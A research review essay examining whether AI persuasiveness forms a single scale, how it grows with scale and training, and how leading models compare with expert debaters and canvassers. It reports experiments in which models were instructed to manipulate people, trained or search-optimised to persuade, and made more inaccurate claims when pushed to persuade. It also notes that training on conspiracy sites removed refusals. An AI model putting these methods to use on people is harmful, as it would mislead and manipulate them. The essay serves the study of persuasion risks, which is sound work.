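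The model did best in finance, where both versions were better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to stake their bonus. On policy, both versions were better than the cards at changing opinions and collecting signatures, but not at raising donations. The model did worst on health, where the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards did, but the other version strengthened fewer than the cards, and neither had a significant effect on what people did.

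Results also differed by country on every measure in all three subjects. India differed significantly from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US mostly resembled each other. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more convinced. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of who tries to persuade them.

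In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) concludes that "success in one domain does not predict success in another". This is a fair warning against assuming that a model's result on one subject will carry over to others. But DeepMind tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiments show that its effects varied, not whether several persuaders would keep the same order. If every other model also did best in finance and worst in health, persuasive ability could still form a single scale.

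The closest available comparison of persuaders is between the model and the cards, and their order changed with the topic. Without manipulative instructions, the model was better than the cards at strengthening opinions on policy and finance, but worse on health. However, the cards presented a different kind of material on each topic. Participants thought they were reading summaries of search results on policy, analysts' views on finance and focus-group reviews on health. The health cards were unusually effective, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more. They also suspect that the model's safety training made it duller on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

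### Comparisons of AI with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons of language models with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is not a detectable difference. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older than the systems that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with expert humans in 2026.

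The studies behind the average disagree a good deal. Hölbling and colleagues attribute 76% of the variation to real differences and the rest to chance, and they infer that persuasiveness depends strongly on context. The percentage alone can't support that inference. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) point out in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that it is a proportion and doesn't show how far apart the results are. With enough participants, chance contributes almost nothing, so even trivial differences would produce a high percentage.

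A prediction interval is more useful, because it estimates where the next similar study's result will probably fall. Calculated roughly from the pooled result and the sample sizes, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.25 standard deviations. An AI could therefore plausibly lose to humans in one setting and beat them in another. But the studies used different models and different humans, so this isn't strictly a rank reversal, and the AI may have won where the humans were weak persuaders.

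Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the model, the subject or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation between studies. None made a significant difference by itself. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but that analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve results. It also implied that the GPT-3 generation was more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation once the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe. They warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

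### Tactics that work in one place and fail in another

Researchers have compared tactics far more often than persuaders. O'Keefe and Hoeken gathered 1,149 studies, with about 280,000 participants, that tested 30 choices in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The better option was usually only slightly better. The typical correlation was about 0.10, roughly the difference between persuading 55% of people and 45%.

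More importantly for a single scale, the option that was better on average was rarely better everywhere. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so that option could easily do worse in the next study. For example, stories beat other formats by 0.07 on average, but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.24. Specifying two conditions, such as the type of audience and the medium, rarely ruled out a reversal. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 214 such combinations, and the interval still included both signs in 211 of them.

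One of the two exceptions is a sales trick called "disrupt-then-reframe", in which the persuader says something slightly confusing and then restates the offer attractively. The other is giving more evidence, which beat giving less with an interval from 0.04 to 0.40. The second exception gives more support to a single scale, since some persuaders know more than others and could have more evidence to give on almost any topic.

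Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture among AI persuaders in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They tested eleven psychological strategies for convincing AI listeners of false claims, for instance that a writer who had worked in Munich had really worked in Paris. The 1,919 claims covered four subjects. With three of the four models, no strategy came first in every subject. With GPT-4o, the fluency effect, which relies on making a message easy to take in, came first in all four.

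Many of the reversals between topics were tiny. With the model Falcon, repetition beat fluency on cultural facts by 79.1% to 78.9%, a meaningless difference. The larger reversals were between models. With Llama, presenting the claim as scarce information succeeded 42% of the time and repetition only 26%. With Qwen, repetition succeeded 55% of the time and scarcity 46%. But in this part of the study each model was trying to persuade a copy of itself, so Llama and Qwen could differ in how they respond to repetition or in how well they use it.

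In the DeepMind experiments, people also responded differently to different tactics. In the policy conversations, they tended to change their opinions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged another group. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but usually produced no significant gain in persuasion.

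All this evidence is about tactics, and a persuader can use more than one. Someone who could tell which tactic suits which listener would do at least as well with every audience as a persuader who used only one tactic. Persuaders could therefore still fall on a single scale even though the best tactic changes with the audience, just as chess players can be ranked even though no opening is best against everyone.

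Choosing the right tactic is difficult. Ju and colleagues tried to teach three models to do this by training them on 3,000 false facts, rewarding messages that had worked over those that had failed. When the models then chose their own approach, Llama's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%. O'Keefe and Hoeken's results suggest that choosing well is hard for humans too, because the conditions researchers have studied so far barely help predict which option will work better. Nobody in these studies had reliable judgement about tactics, though a persuader who did might be more persuasive than everyone else with every audience.

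### Models persuading other models

Tests in which one model persuades another are much better suited than experiments on people to finding rank reversals. They are cheap enough for every persuader to face every listener, and the listener can start afresh each time.

Ju and colleagues had four models take turns as persuader and listener, and found that the most successful persuader depended on the listener. Falcon did best when the listener was Qwen or another copy of Falcon, which were easier to persuade, while Qwen did best with GPT-4o and Llama, which were harder to persuade. Falcon and Qwen had similar overall success rates, and a single ranking is also least reliable in chess when players are close in strength.

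Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence* favours a common order, since stronger persuader models did better against each of three target models.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) ranks nine models both as persuaders and as sceptics. The score is how far the listener's beliefs shift, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probability distributions before and after the conversation. The score doesn't show the direction of the shift, so a persuader that drove the listener towards the opposite view could score as highly as one that won the listener over.

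The listeners in all these tests were AI models, which are a questionable substitute for people. These models are trained to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and they have no money, friends or reputation to lose. A persuader might rank highly with them because it can get around their training, a skill that may be useless on a human juror.

### The case for a common order

Experiments on political persuasion provide the best evidence that audiences differ less in how they respond to arguments than one might think. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that almost everyone moves at least a little in the direction of new information, and that different groups move by similar amounts. For example, an argument for more immigration makes both Republicans and Democrats slightly more favourable to it, although the two groups remain far apart.

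Coppock distinguishes a strong form of this claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, that information doesn't move some groups towards a position and others away from it. The strong form is easy to refute, but none of the experiments in Coppock's book contradicts the weak one. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, Republicans recruited online moved 1.13 points towards the proposal and Democrats 0.54. Among people who worked in or around policymaking, Republicans moved 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29.

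If each persuader moved every group by the same amount, the order of persuaders would be the same in every group. If the amounts are only similar, the order is guaranteed to stay the same only when effects differ more between persuaders than between groups. For example, persuader A might move Republicans by 5 points and Democrats by 3, while persuader B moves both by 4. Everyone has moved in the same direction by a similar amount, as Coppock describes, but A is better with Republicans and B with Democrats. Rival messages will often be this close, since the usual effect of an article or advertisement is only about five points.

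Coppock also doesn't count group cues as persuasive information. One such cue is learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill, which usually makes Republican voters keener on it and Democratic voters less keen. Anyone ranking persuaders has to count group cues, because a human persuader usually has an allegiance. Two senators from different parties could give the same speech in two towns, and each might be the better persuader in one of them.

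Other forms of matching seem to matter less. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people to see whether small average effects were hiding large effects on particular viewers. The effects were small whoever the sender and the viewer were. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* looked at door-to-door visits and video calls about subjects such as abortion and immigration. Across eight experiments, persuaders did not reliably do better with people who shared, for example, their gender. If they had, male and female persuaders would routinely have switched rank depending on the listener's gender.

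Research on intelligence offers a more general argument for a common order. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. General intelligence also correlates with performance in most jobs. If success in fields as different as engineering and management has a shared cause, success in persuading students and judges probably does too.

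Even when skill with one audience correlates with skill with another, however, many pairs of persuaders will change order. If skill with students and skill with judges both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, the better of two randomly chosen persuaders with students will also be better with judges only two times in three. Even at a correlation of 0.8, about one pair in five reverses. Reversals are much rarer when the gap is wide. At a correlation of 0.5, a persuader who is four standard deviations ahead with students will be ahead with judges about 95% of the time. This is perhaps the best argument for a common order for AI, since a system far above humans with one audience would probably be above them with most others, even if excellent human persuaders can't be ranked among themselves. The argument assumes that the correlation holds for AI systems, whose mixture of strengths may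 be quite unlike a person's.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters Elo ratings. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the story then picked an answer. The 20 debaters were built from four language models with various aids, such as writing several arguments and submitting the most convincing one. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others. So persuaders can be given chess-style ratings, at least for one task.

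The ratings are weaker evidence for a single scale than they look, because the method assumes much of what would need to be proved. Khan and colleagues assume that a debater performs equally well across all the questions. Each debater had only four matches, out of nineteen possible opponents, which leaves few chances to notice a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo ratings can be fitted even to rock-paper-scissors, so a test of the scale would have to use the ratings to predict matches that were not used to fit them.

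Khan and colleagues varied both the judge and the side each debater argued, either of which could have changed the debaters' order. With other AI models as judges, the ratings changed, and stronger judges produced a wider spread between the best and worst debaters. A change in spread doesn't reverse anyone's rank, so the weaker judges may just have been less discerning. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and the advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. Skill at defending the truth therefore doesn't rise at quite the same rate as skill at defending a falsehood, even within this narrow task.

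### Which data would decide the matter

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to one of several persuaders, across several topics and audiences, and measure the same outcome each time. DeepMind has published the materials for its nine experiments, so the simplest version would be to repeat them with, say, five different models. If the models ranked in the same order for British investors, Indian patients and the other groups tested, that would be good evidence for a single scale.

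Testing whether persuaders keep the same order across topics and audiences would require many participants. DeepMind's participants were divided among 27 groups of roughly 370. With groups of that size and success rates of around 30%, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about ten percentage points between two persuaders. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,300 people per group, so a study of five models in nine settings would need nearly 60,000. Such a study would also make 360 comparisons in which two models could switch order (ten pairs of models, each compared across 36 pairs of settings), and some reversals would appear by chance. The researchers would have to replicate any striking reversal with new participants before believing it.

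They should also include persuaders of very different average ability. If only persuaders of similar ability switch ranks, a single scale is a good approximation, as it is in chess. If a persuader who is 20 points ahead on finance falls clearly behind on health, the approximation fails even for large gaps, where people would most want to rely on it.

Even this experiment could only compare groups, because two persuaders can't both be tested on the same person. One model could be more persuasive on average in every group the researchers examined and still be less persuasive with a minority of people spread across those groups.

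## Whether persuasiveness rises with general capability

Without a single ranking of persuaders across tasks, "more persuasive" means little unless the task is specified. Most experiments with AI test how well it shifts adults' opinions on political issues. Researchers can check whether more capable systems do this better. They usually use scale as a proxy for capability, because larger models do better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scale means either the amount of computation used to train a model or the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

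Simply comparing small models with large ones would be misleading. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then shape its behaviour (post-training). The companies with the largest models also do elaborate post-training, so if their models persuade best, the cause could be size or post-training.

### Separating scale from post-training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, isolated the effect of scale by giving a set of open models the same post-training, on 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation unrelated to persuasion. These models ranged from 500 million to 405 billion parameters, and the largest took about 5,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. They also tested models as developers had released them, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3. In all, 19 models argued with 76,977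 British adults about 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

Other things being equal, scale makes models more persuasive at this task. Among the models with identical post-training, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, it rose by 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). From this, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that 10 times the computation of the leading models of 2025 would add 1.59 points to an effect of 10.6, and that 100 times would add 3.19.

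The models that companies release differ in more than scale, and among them the trend was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation. The interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so scale could still matter for these models, and outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much computation, roughly. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Those two versions probably differ only in their post-training. If so, the change in post-training added more than the predicted gain from 100 times the computation.

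### What training and prompting for persuasion add

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain. The other method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

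Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. Computation would have to increase about 29-fold to produce the same gain, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which probably took 50 times as much computation to train. Leading closed models gained only 0.6 points from the method, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

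Instructions also mattered. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added only 0.4 points.

The gains in persuasiveness came with losses in accuracy. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information,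 it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate, as one would expect if both traits reflected general capability. But the changes that made leading models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so a rise in persuasiveness isn't a reliable sign that a model has become more capable in general.

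### Diminishing returns in single messages

Scale mattered even less among large models in an earlier experiment. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words and tested them in a study with 25,982 US adults. The models ranged from 70 million parameters to the leading systems of early 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and the 22 open models again had identical post-training. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. One open model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, which is probably more than 40 times larger.

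The predicted gain from further scaling depends on which curve is fitted to the results. A straight line against the logarithm of model size predicts a gain of 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A curve that levels off fitted somewhat better, and it predicts a gain of less than 1 point for a model 10 times larger than the leading ones and about 1.25 points for one 100 times larger. A power law predicts a gain of up to 5 points, but it fitted less well. The data come from existing models, so they can't show what much larger ones would do.

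Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the reason that larger models were more persuasive. They found that a "task completion" score predicted persuasiveness, while message length, readability and emotional or moral language didn't explain the difference. The score, from 0 to 3, measured whether a message was legible, on the right topic and on the right side of the argument. Models that averaged 2 or less were completely unpersuasive. The leading models already scored 3, so they had no room to improve on it. After adjusting for this score, the remaining effect of model size was not statistically significant.

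If this explanation is right, scaling mainly improved the models' ability to write a competent paragraph, and once they could do that, they had little left to gain. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that task completion may be a proxy for something else they did not measure. In a conversation, unlike in a single message, the persuader also has to answer objections and produce relevant facts when asked, which may be why persuasiveness kept rising with scale in the *Levers* experiments.

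### Newer models

Models have become far more capable since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Conversations with the models changed more minds than campaign advertisements did. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between the two. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

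Chen and colleagues' ranking of the models gives this conclusion only weak support. They note that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about double what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Yet in their first experiment Grok 4 came last of four models on immigration and third on the minimum wage, while Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both. The instruction to use facts and evidence also did not work for every model. It slightly helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

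*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models moved British opinions by 13.9 points, 3.3 more than the 10.6 in the *Levers* experiments. Greater capability may explain little of this difference, although it looks like faster progress because, by the earlier trend, the same gain would take more than 100 times the computation. The models in the 2026 study were always instructed to use facts and evidence, which by itself had added 2.3 points in the *Levers* experiments. They also argued about ten issues that expert debaters had picked as the easiest to argue persuasively.

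### The same law in chess, with a different result

At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, doubling the computation adds about half a point, and each additional point takes 4.3 times as much computation as the one before. Raising the effect from 10.6 points to 20 would take about 800,000 times the computation of a leading 2025 model. Given the uncertainty in the trend, that estimate ranges from about 26,000 to 600 million times. All of these figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

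Chess programs have followed the same kind of law. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that every tenfold increase in computation went with a gain of 242 Elo points. Between 1957 and 2019, the computation programs used grew by a factor of 100 million. By 2021, the best program was rated 3547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached.

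A tenfold increase in computation improves the odds of success much more in chess than in persuasion. In chess it adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four. A program that starts level with its opponent will score 80% after one such increase and 94% after two. A rough equivalent in persuasion is an audience in which half the people already agree with a proposal, with each point of shift counted as one more person in a hundred who agrees. A leading 2025 model would raise agreement to 60.6%, and a model with ten times the computation would raise it to 62.2%, which multiplies the odds of agreement by only 1.07. The comparison is loose, because the experiments measured average ratings and a listener isn't an opponent. Still, another hundred-millionfold increase, like the one behind the rise of chess programs, would add less than 13 points.

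Thompson and colleagues measured the computation that chess programs use during play, when they search ahead through possible moves, whereas the persuasion studies varied only the size of the model and the computation used in training. The closest thing to search in the *Levers* experiments was drafting a dozen replies and sending the best, which is a search only one move deep. A persuader that searched more deeply might gain more from extra computation, if it could predict how people would respond.

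### Why a changed mind is a poor training signal

Chess programs can also learn from millions of games against themselves, because the rules determine immediately who has won. Proof-checking software provides similar feedback in mathematics. But a developer training a program to persuade has to try its messages on people and measure what they think afterwards.

Measurements of persuasion are noisy. If opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader's wording, an experimenter would need about 6,400 conversations with each of two styles of reply to reliably detect a one-point difference between them. By contrast, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid from a single attempt.

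Measuring lasting persuasion can also be slow. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer who wants lasting change therefore has to wait months for each result, because rewarding immediate agreement may train a system to win agreement that soon fades.

The reward model in the *Levers* experiments learned from human conversations and made other models more persuasive. This contradicts the strong version of some sceptics' claim that nobody can train persuasion at scale and that models will not pick it up from pre-training either. A large AI company could easily afford to collect a million such conversations. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the payments would come to around £2.8 million. The UK AI Security Institute's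 policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with the conversations' results to train persuasive models.

It is less clear which kinds of training work. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to persuade, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's ratings more than the other. They tested the model after each stage, along with GPT-4 and a neutral text, on 835 Americans.

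Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Further training on the pairs added only 0.03. This is nearly the opposite of the *Levers* result, in which imitating successful conversations had no effect but learning to predict success helped. The difference may be because Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model trained on conspiracy websites, which could learn more from good examples than an ordinary chat model could. They also took the pairs from the same collection as the examples, so the third stage contained little new information. With about 175 people in each group, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations from the pairs could easily have gone unnoticed.

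GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text in this experiment, while the small model trained on persuasive arguments moved attitudes about three times as far. GPT-4 has persuaded people in many other studies, so this result may partly reflect the particular texts or how participants read them. Still, it is consistent with the *Levers* finding that targeted training can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one.

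### Training on simulated people

Developers could avoid most of the cost and delay of training a persuader on people by using simulated listeners instead. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many messages and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Another language model played the listener and chose one of seven positions on a claim after reading each message. The persuader's reward depended on how far the listener moved towards the desired position. After training, a model with only 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models, and its improvement held with listeners built on other models.

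In longer conversations, a reward at the end doesn't show which reply persuaded the target. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) addresses this by tracking the simulated target's beliefs and rewarding the persuader throughout the conversation. The method also worked on simulated targets that weren't used in training.

These experiments show that developers can train persuasion cheaply and at scale when the targets are models, but not yet that the skill carries over to people. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the simulated listener's changes of mind looked reasonable. They also cite earlier research in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists further problems with simulated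 users, including bias, behaviour that drifts over time and sensitivity to the wording of instructions.

A persuader trained on simulated listeners may have learned only their blind spots, as the programs that beat KataGo did. If it also persuades unfamiliar listeners, it is less likely to have learned only one model's quirks. But developers train most language models on similar text, so the listeners may share weaknesses that people lack. The obvious test is to compare the trained persuader with its untrained version on human participants.

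### Searching for the message that works

Like Mowshowitz's "persuasion monster", a system could also simulate its target during the conversation, try many possible messages on the simulation, and send the one that worked best.

How much this would help depends on the number of messages tried and on the quality of the simulation. If the true effects of the messages follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a random message is

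gain = r × s × m

where r is the correlation between the simulation's predictions and the true effects, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and m is how many standard deviations above average the best of the candidates will typically be. For 12 candidates m is about 1.6, for 1,000 it is 3.2, and for a million it is 4.9. In the single-message study, s was about 3.4 points after allowing for differences between models and issues. With that figure, the expected gains in percentage points are:

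| Candidates tried | Poor simulation (r = 0.3) | Good simulation (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Improving the simulation helps a persuader much more than searching longer. A persuader with a poor simulation has to try a million messages to gain as much as one with a good simulation gains from 12. The large gains in the bottom row are also optimistic, because they assume that the bell curve holds at its extremes and that the simulation's errors are random. A search through a million messages is likely to turn up some that the simulation badly overrates.

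Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested whether larger models simulate people better. They had 85 models of the same design predict, in multiple-choice problems, how different groups answer opinion surveys, what people choose in psychology experiments, and how individuals' lives change over the years. Models trained with more computation did steadily better on all three, across a hundredfold range. They also tested 35 other models, some much larger, to see how skill at simulation relates to general ability.

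General ability explained 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadian opinions, but only 6% for Pakistani opinions, probably because English-language training text contains much more about Canada. Common sense mattered more than programming or multi-step reasoning in predicting Canadian opinions, so progress in mathematics and coding may not bring equal progress in simulating people. About a third of the psychology tasks, including some on attitudes to risk, looked unlikely to improve through scale alone. The best model was right 65% of the time when predicting people's lives, and gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the computation.

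Larger models should get better at predicting what well-documented groups think. But a persuader that relies on search needs to predict how one person will react to one message, and larger models did not reliably capture individual peculiarities. The small benefit from personal information in the *Levers* experiments is consistent with this, although it could also mean that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. Ziems and colleagues didn't test conversations, so nobody yet knows how quickly simulations of a live exchange will improve.

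### The argument from evolution

Another argument for expecting slow progress is that natural selection has already brought humans nearer the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. This is convincing about mathematics but weaker about persuasion, because selection acted on listeners too. Someone who could be talked into giving away their food would have left fewer descendants. If speakers and listeners improved together, people could be hard to persuade even though the best human speakers are far from the best possible. Defences that evolved against human speakers might also work less well against a machine that persuades in another way.

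Human bodies also limited how persuasive natural selection could make people. A person can say only so much in a minute and remember only so many facts, whereas AI's advantage over expert humans in text conversations seems to come largely from how much information it supplies. Evolution did not prepare people for text conversations with strangers about government policy either, so even the best possible face-to-face persuader might do poorly at this.

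Language models can learn to persuade by imitating people, because the text they learn from contains an enormous amount of human persuasion. This may explain how a model with 7 billion parameters could write messages as persuasive as people's. Imitation can make it easy for a system to reach roughly human level, but it helps less beyond that.

The slow gains that followed could mean that humans were already near the limit, or that the training signal was poor. Training a capable model on millions of well-measured human conversations would be one way to distinguish these explanations. If the model still improved only slightly, the evolutionary explanation would become more plausible. A large improvement would suggest that the poor training signal had limited persuaders.

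## How AI compares with skilled human persuaders, in experiments and outside them

Gains from scale may be slow, but they have been enough to take AI past expert humans in at least one setting. The best evidence is a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared leading models with competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. Its four experiments cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

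### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The first three experiments, like the *Levers* experiments, compared people's opinions before and after a text conversation. The topics were ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Nobody told the targets whether their partner was a person or an AI. They could leave after the second turn, but a typical conversation lasted seven turns.

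The first experiment compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems did better, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised live for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

In the second experiment, the debaters had a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still led by 4.1 percentage points afterwards.

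For the third, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers saw the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The AI's lead over the canvassers was, if anything, bigger than its lead over the coached debaters, so extensive fundraising experience may not help much in a typed argument about pensions.

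All these experts were working outside their usual medium, since debaters make speeches and canvassers mostly talk to people in person. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better by voice or face to face, but they also cite two studies that give less reason to expect this. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text. In the other, skilled and non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

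### The AI that had to write like a human

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to the debaters' average length, 51 words, and slowed its replies to about the debaters' pace, 92 seconds. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit daily until the average matched. Under these conditions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

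The handicap cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Targets also rated the constrained AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims very closely predicted how far opinions moved. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

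This is good evidence that the AI won by supplying more information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts themselves. The handicap also made messages shorter and replies slower, and targets enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood. A long message might persuade partly because it looks thorough. The constrained AI was also still instructed to argue by providing information, which suits long messages better than short ones. A different instruction might have worked better in 51 words, so the tie may understate how persuasive the AI can be at that length.

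Whether the AI is the more skilful persuader depends on whether speed counts as part of skill. A chess program's wins count even though it examines more positions than a person can, and someone who can produce three times as many relevant facts in fifteen minutes is, in the ordinary sense, better at arguing. But the amount of text a persuader can send in a minute also resembles a resource, like the employer's money or the salesman's car. On that view, the AI was about as skilled as the debaters but could send more text in the same time.

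The same side wins a typed conversation under either description, but the two predict different results elsewhere. An advantage in skill, of the kind a single scale describes, should persist when the format changes, as it does in chess, where the best programs beat every human at every time limit. If the advantage is in quantity, it should hold only where the target is willing to read a lot and the topic depends on facts.

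The second view predicts the tie at human length. But the tie doesn't refute a single scale, because that would require humans to win in some format, perhaps one even shorter than 51 words. It does show that we can't assume a lead in one format will hold in another.

A spoken conversation would be a useful test of whether quantity explains the AI's lead. A debater who sends 51 words every 92 seconds produces about 33 words a minute, counting the time spent reading and thinking. People talk several times faster than that, and an AI that spoke much faster than a human would be hard to follow. If quantity is the explanation, most of the lead should disappear in speech. If the lead persisted, the AI would have to be choosing better facts or presenting them better.

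### Raising real money

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Each target received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently been the best persuader in the earlier experiments.

In the June 2026 version, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more, a lead of 10.8 pence. The November 2026 version puts the lead at 14.7 pence and doesn't explain the change. It also describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, while the June figures give 2.7 times. The AI's lead is clear in both versions, but these multiples are unreliable because the canvassers' own effect could have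 been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence.

This result bears on whether persuasive ability forms a single scale, because winning agreement and winning action seem to need different methods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So they gave Claude a narrower instruction, to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. The same model then beat the same profession at a second kind of task, which is some evidence that their ranking holds across both. The experiment did not include a constrained AI, so quantity could again be part of the reason.

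Targets also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, although Claude had instructions to use only one. The largest gap was in getting people to plan how they would give. The higher ratings could reflect broad skill, but people who have just given money may also judge everything their partner said more favorably.

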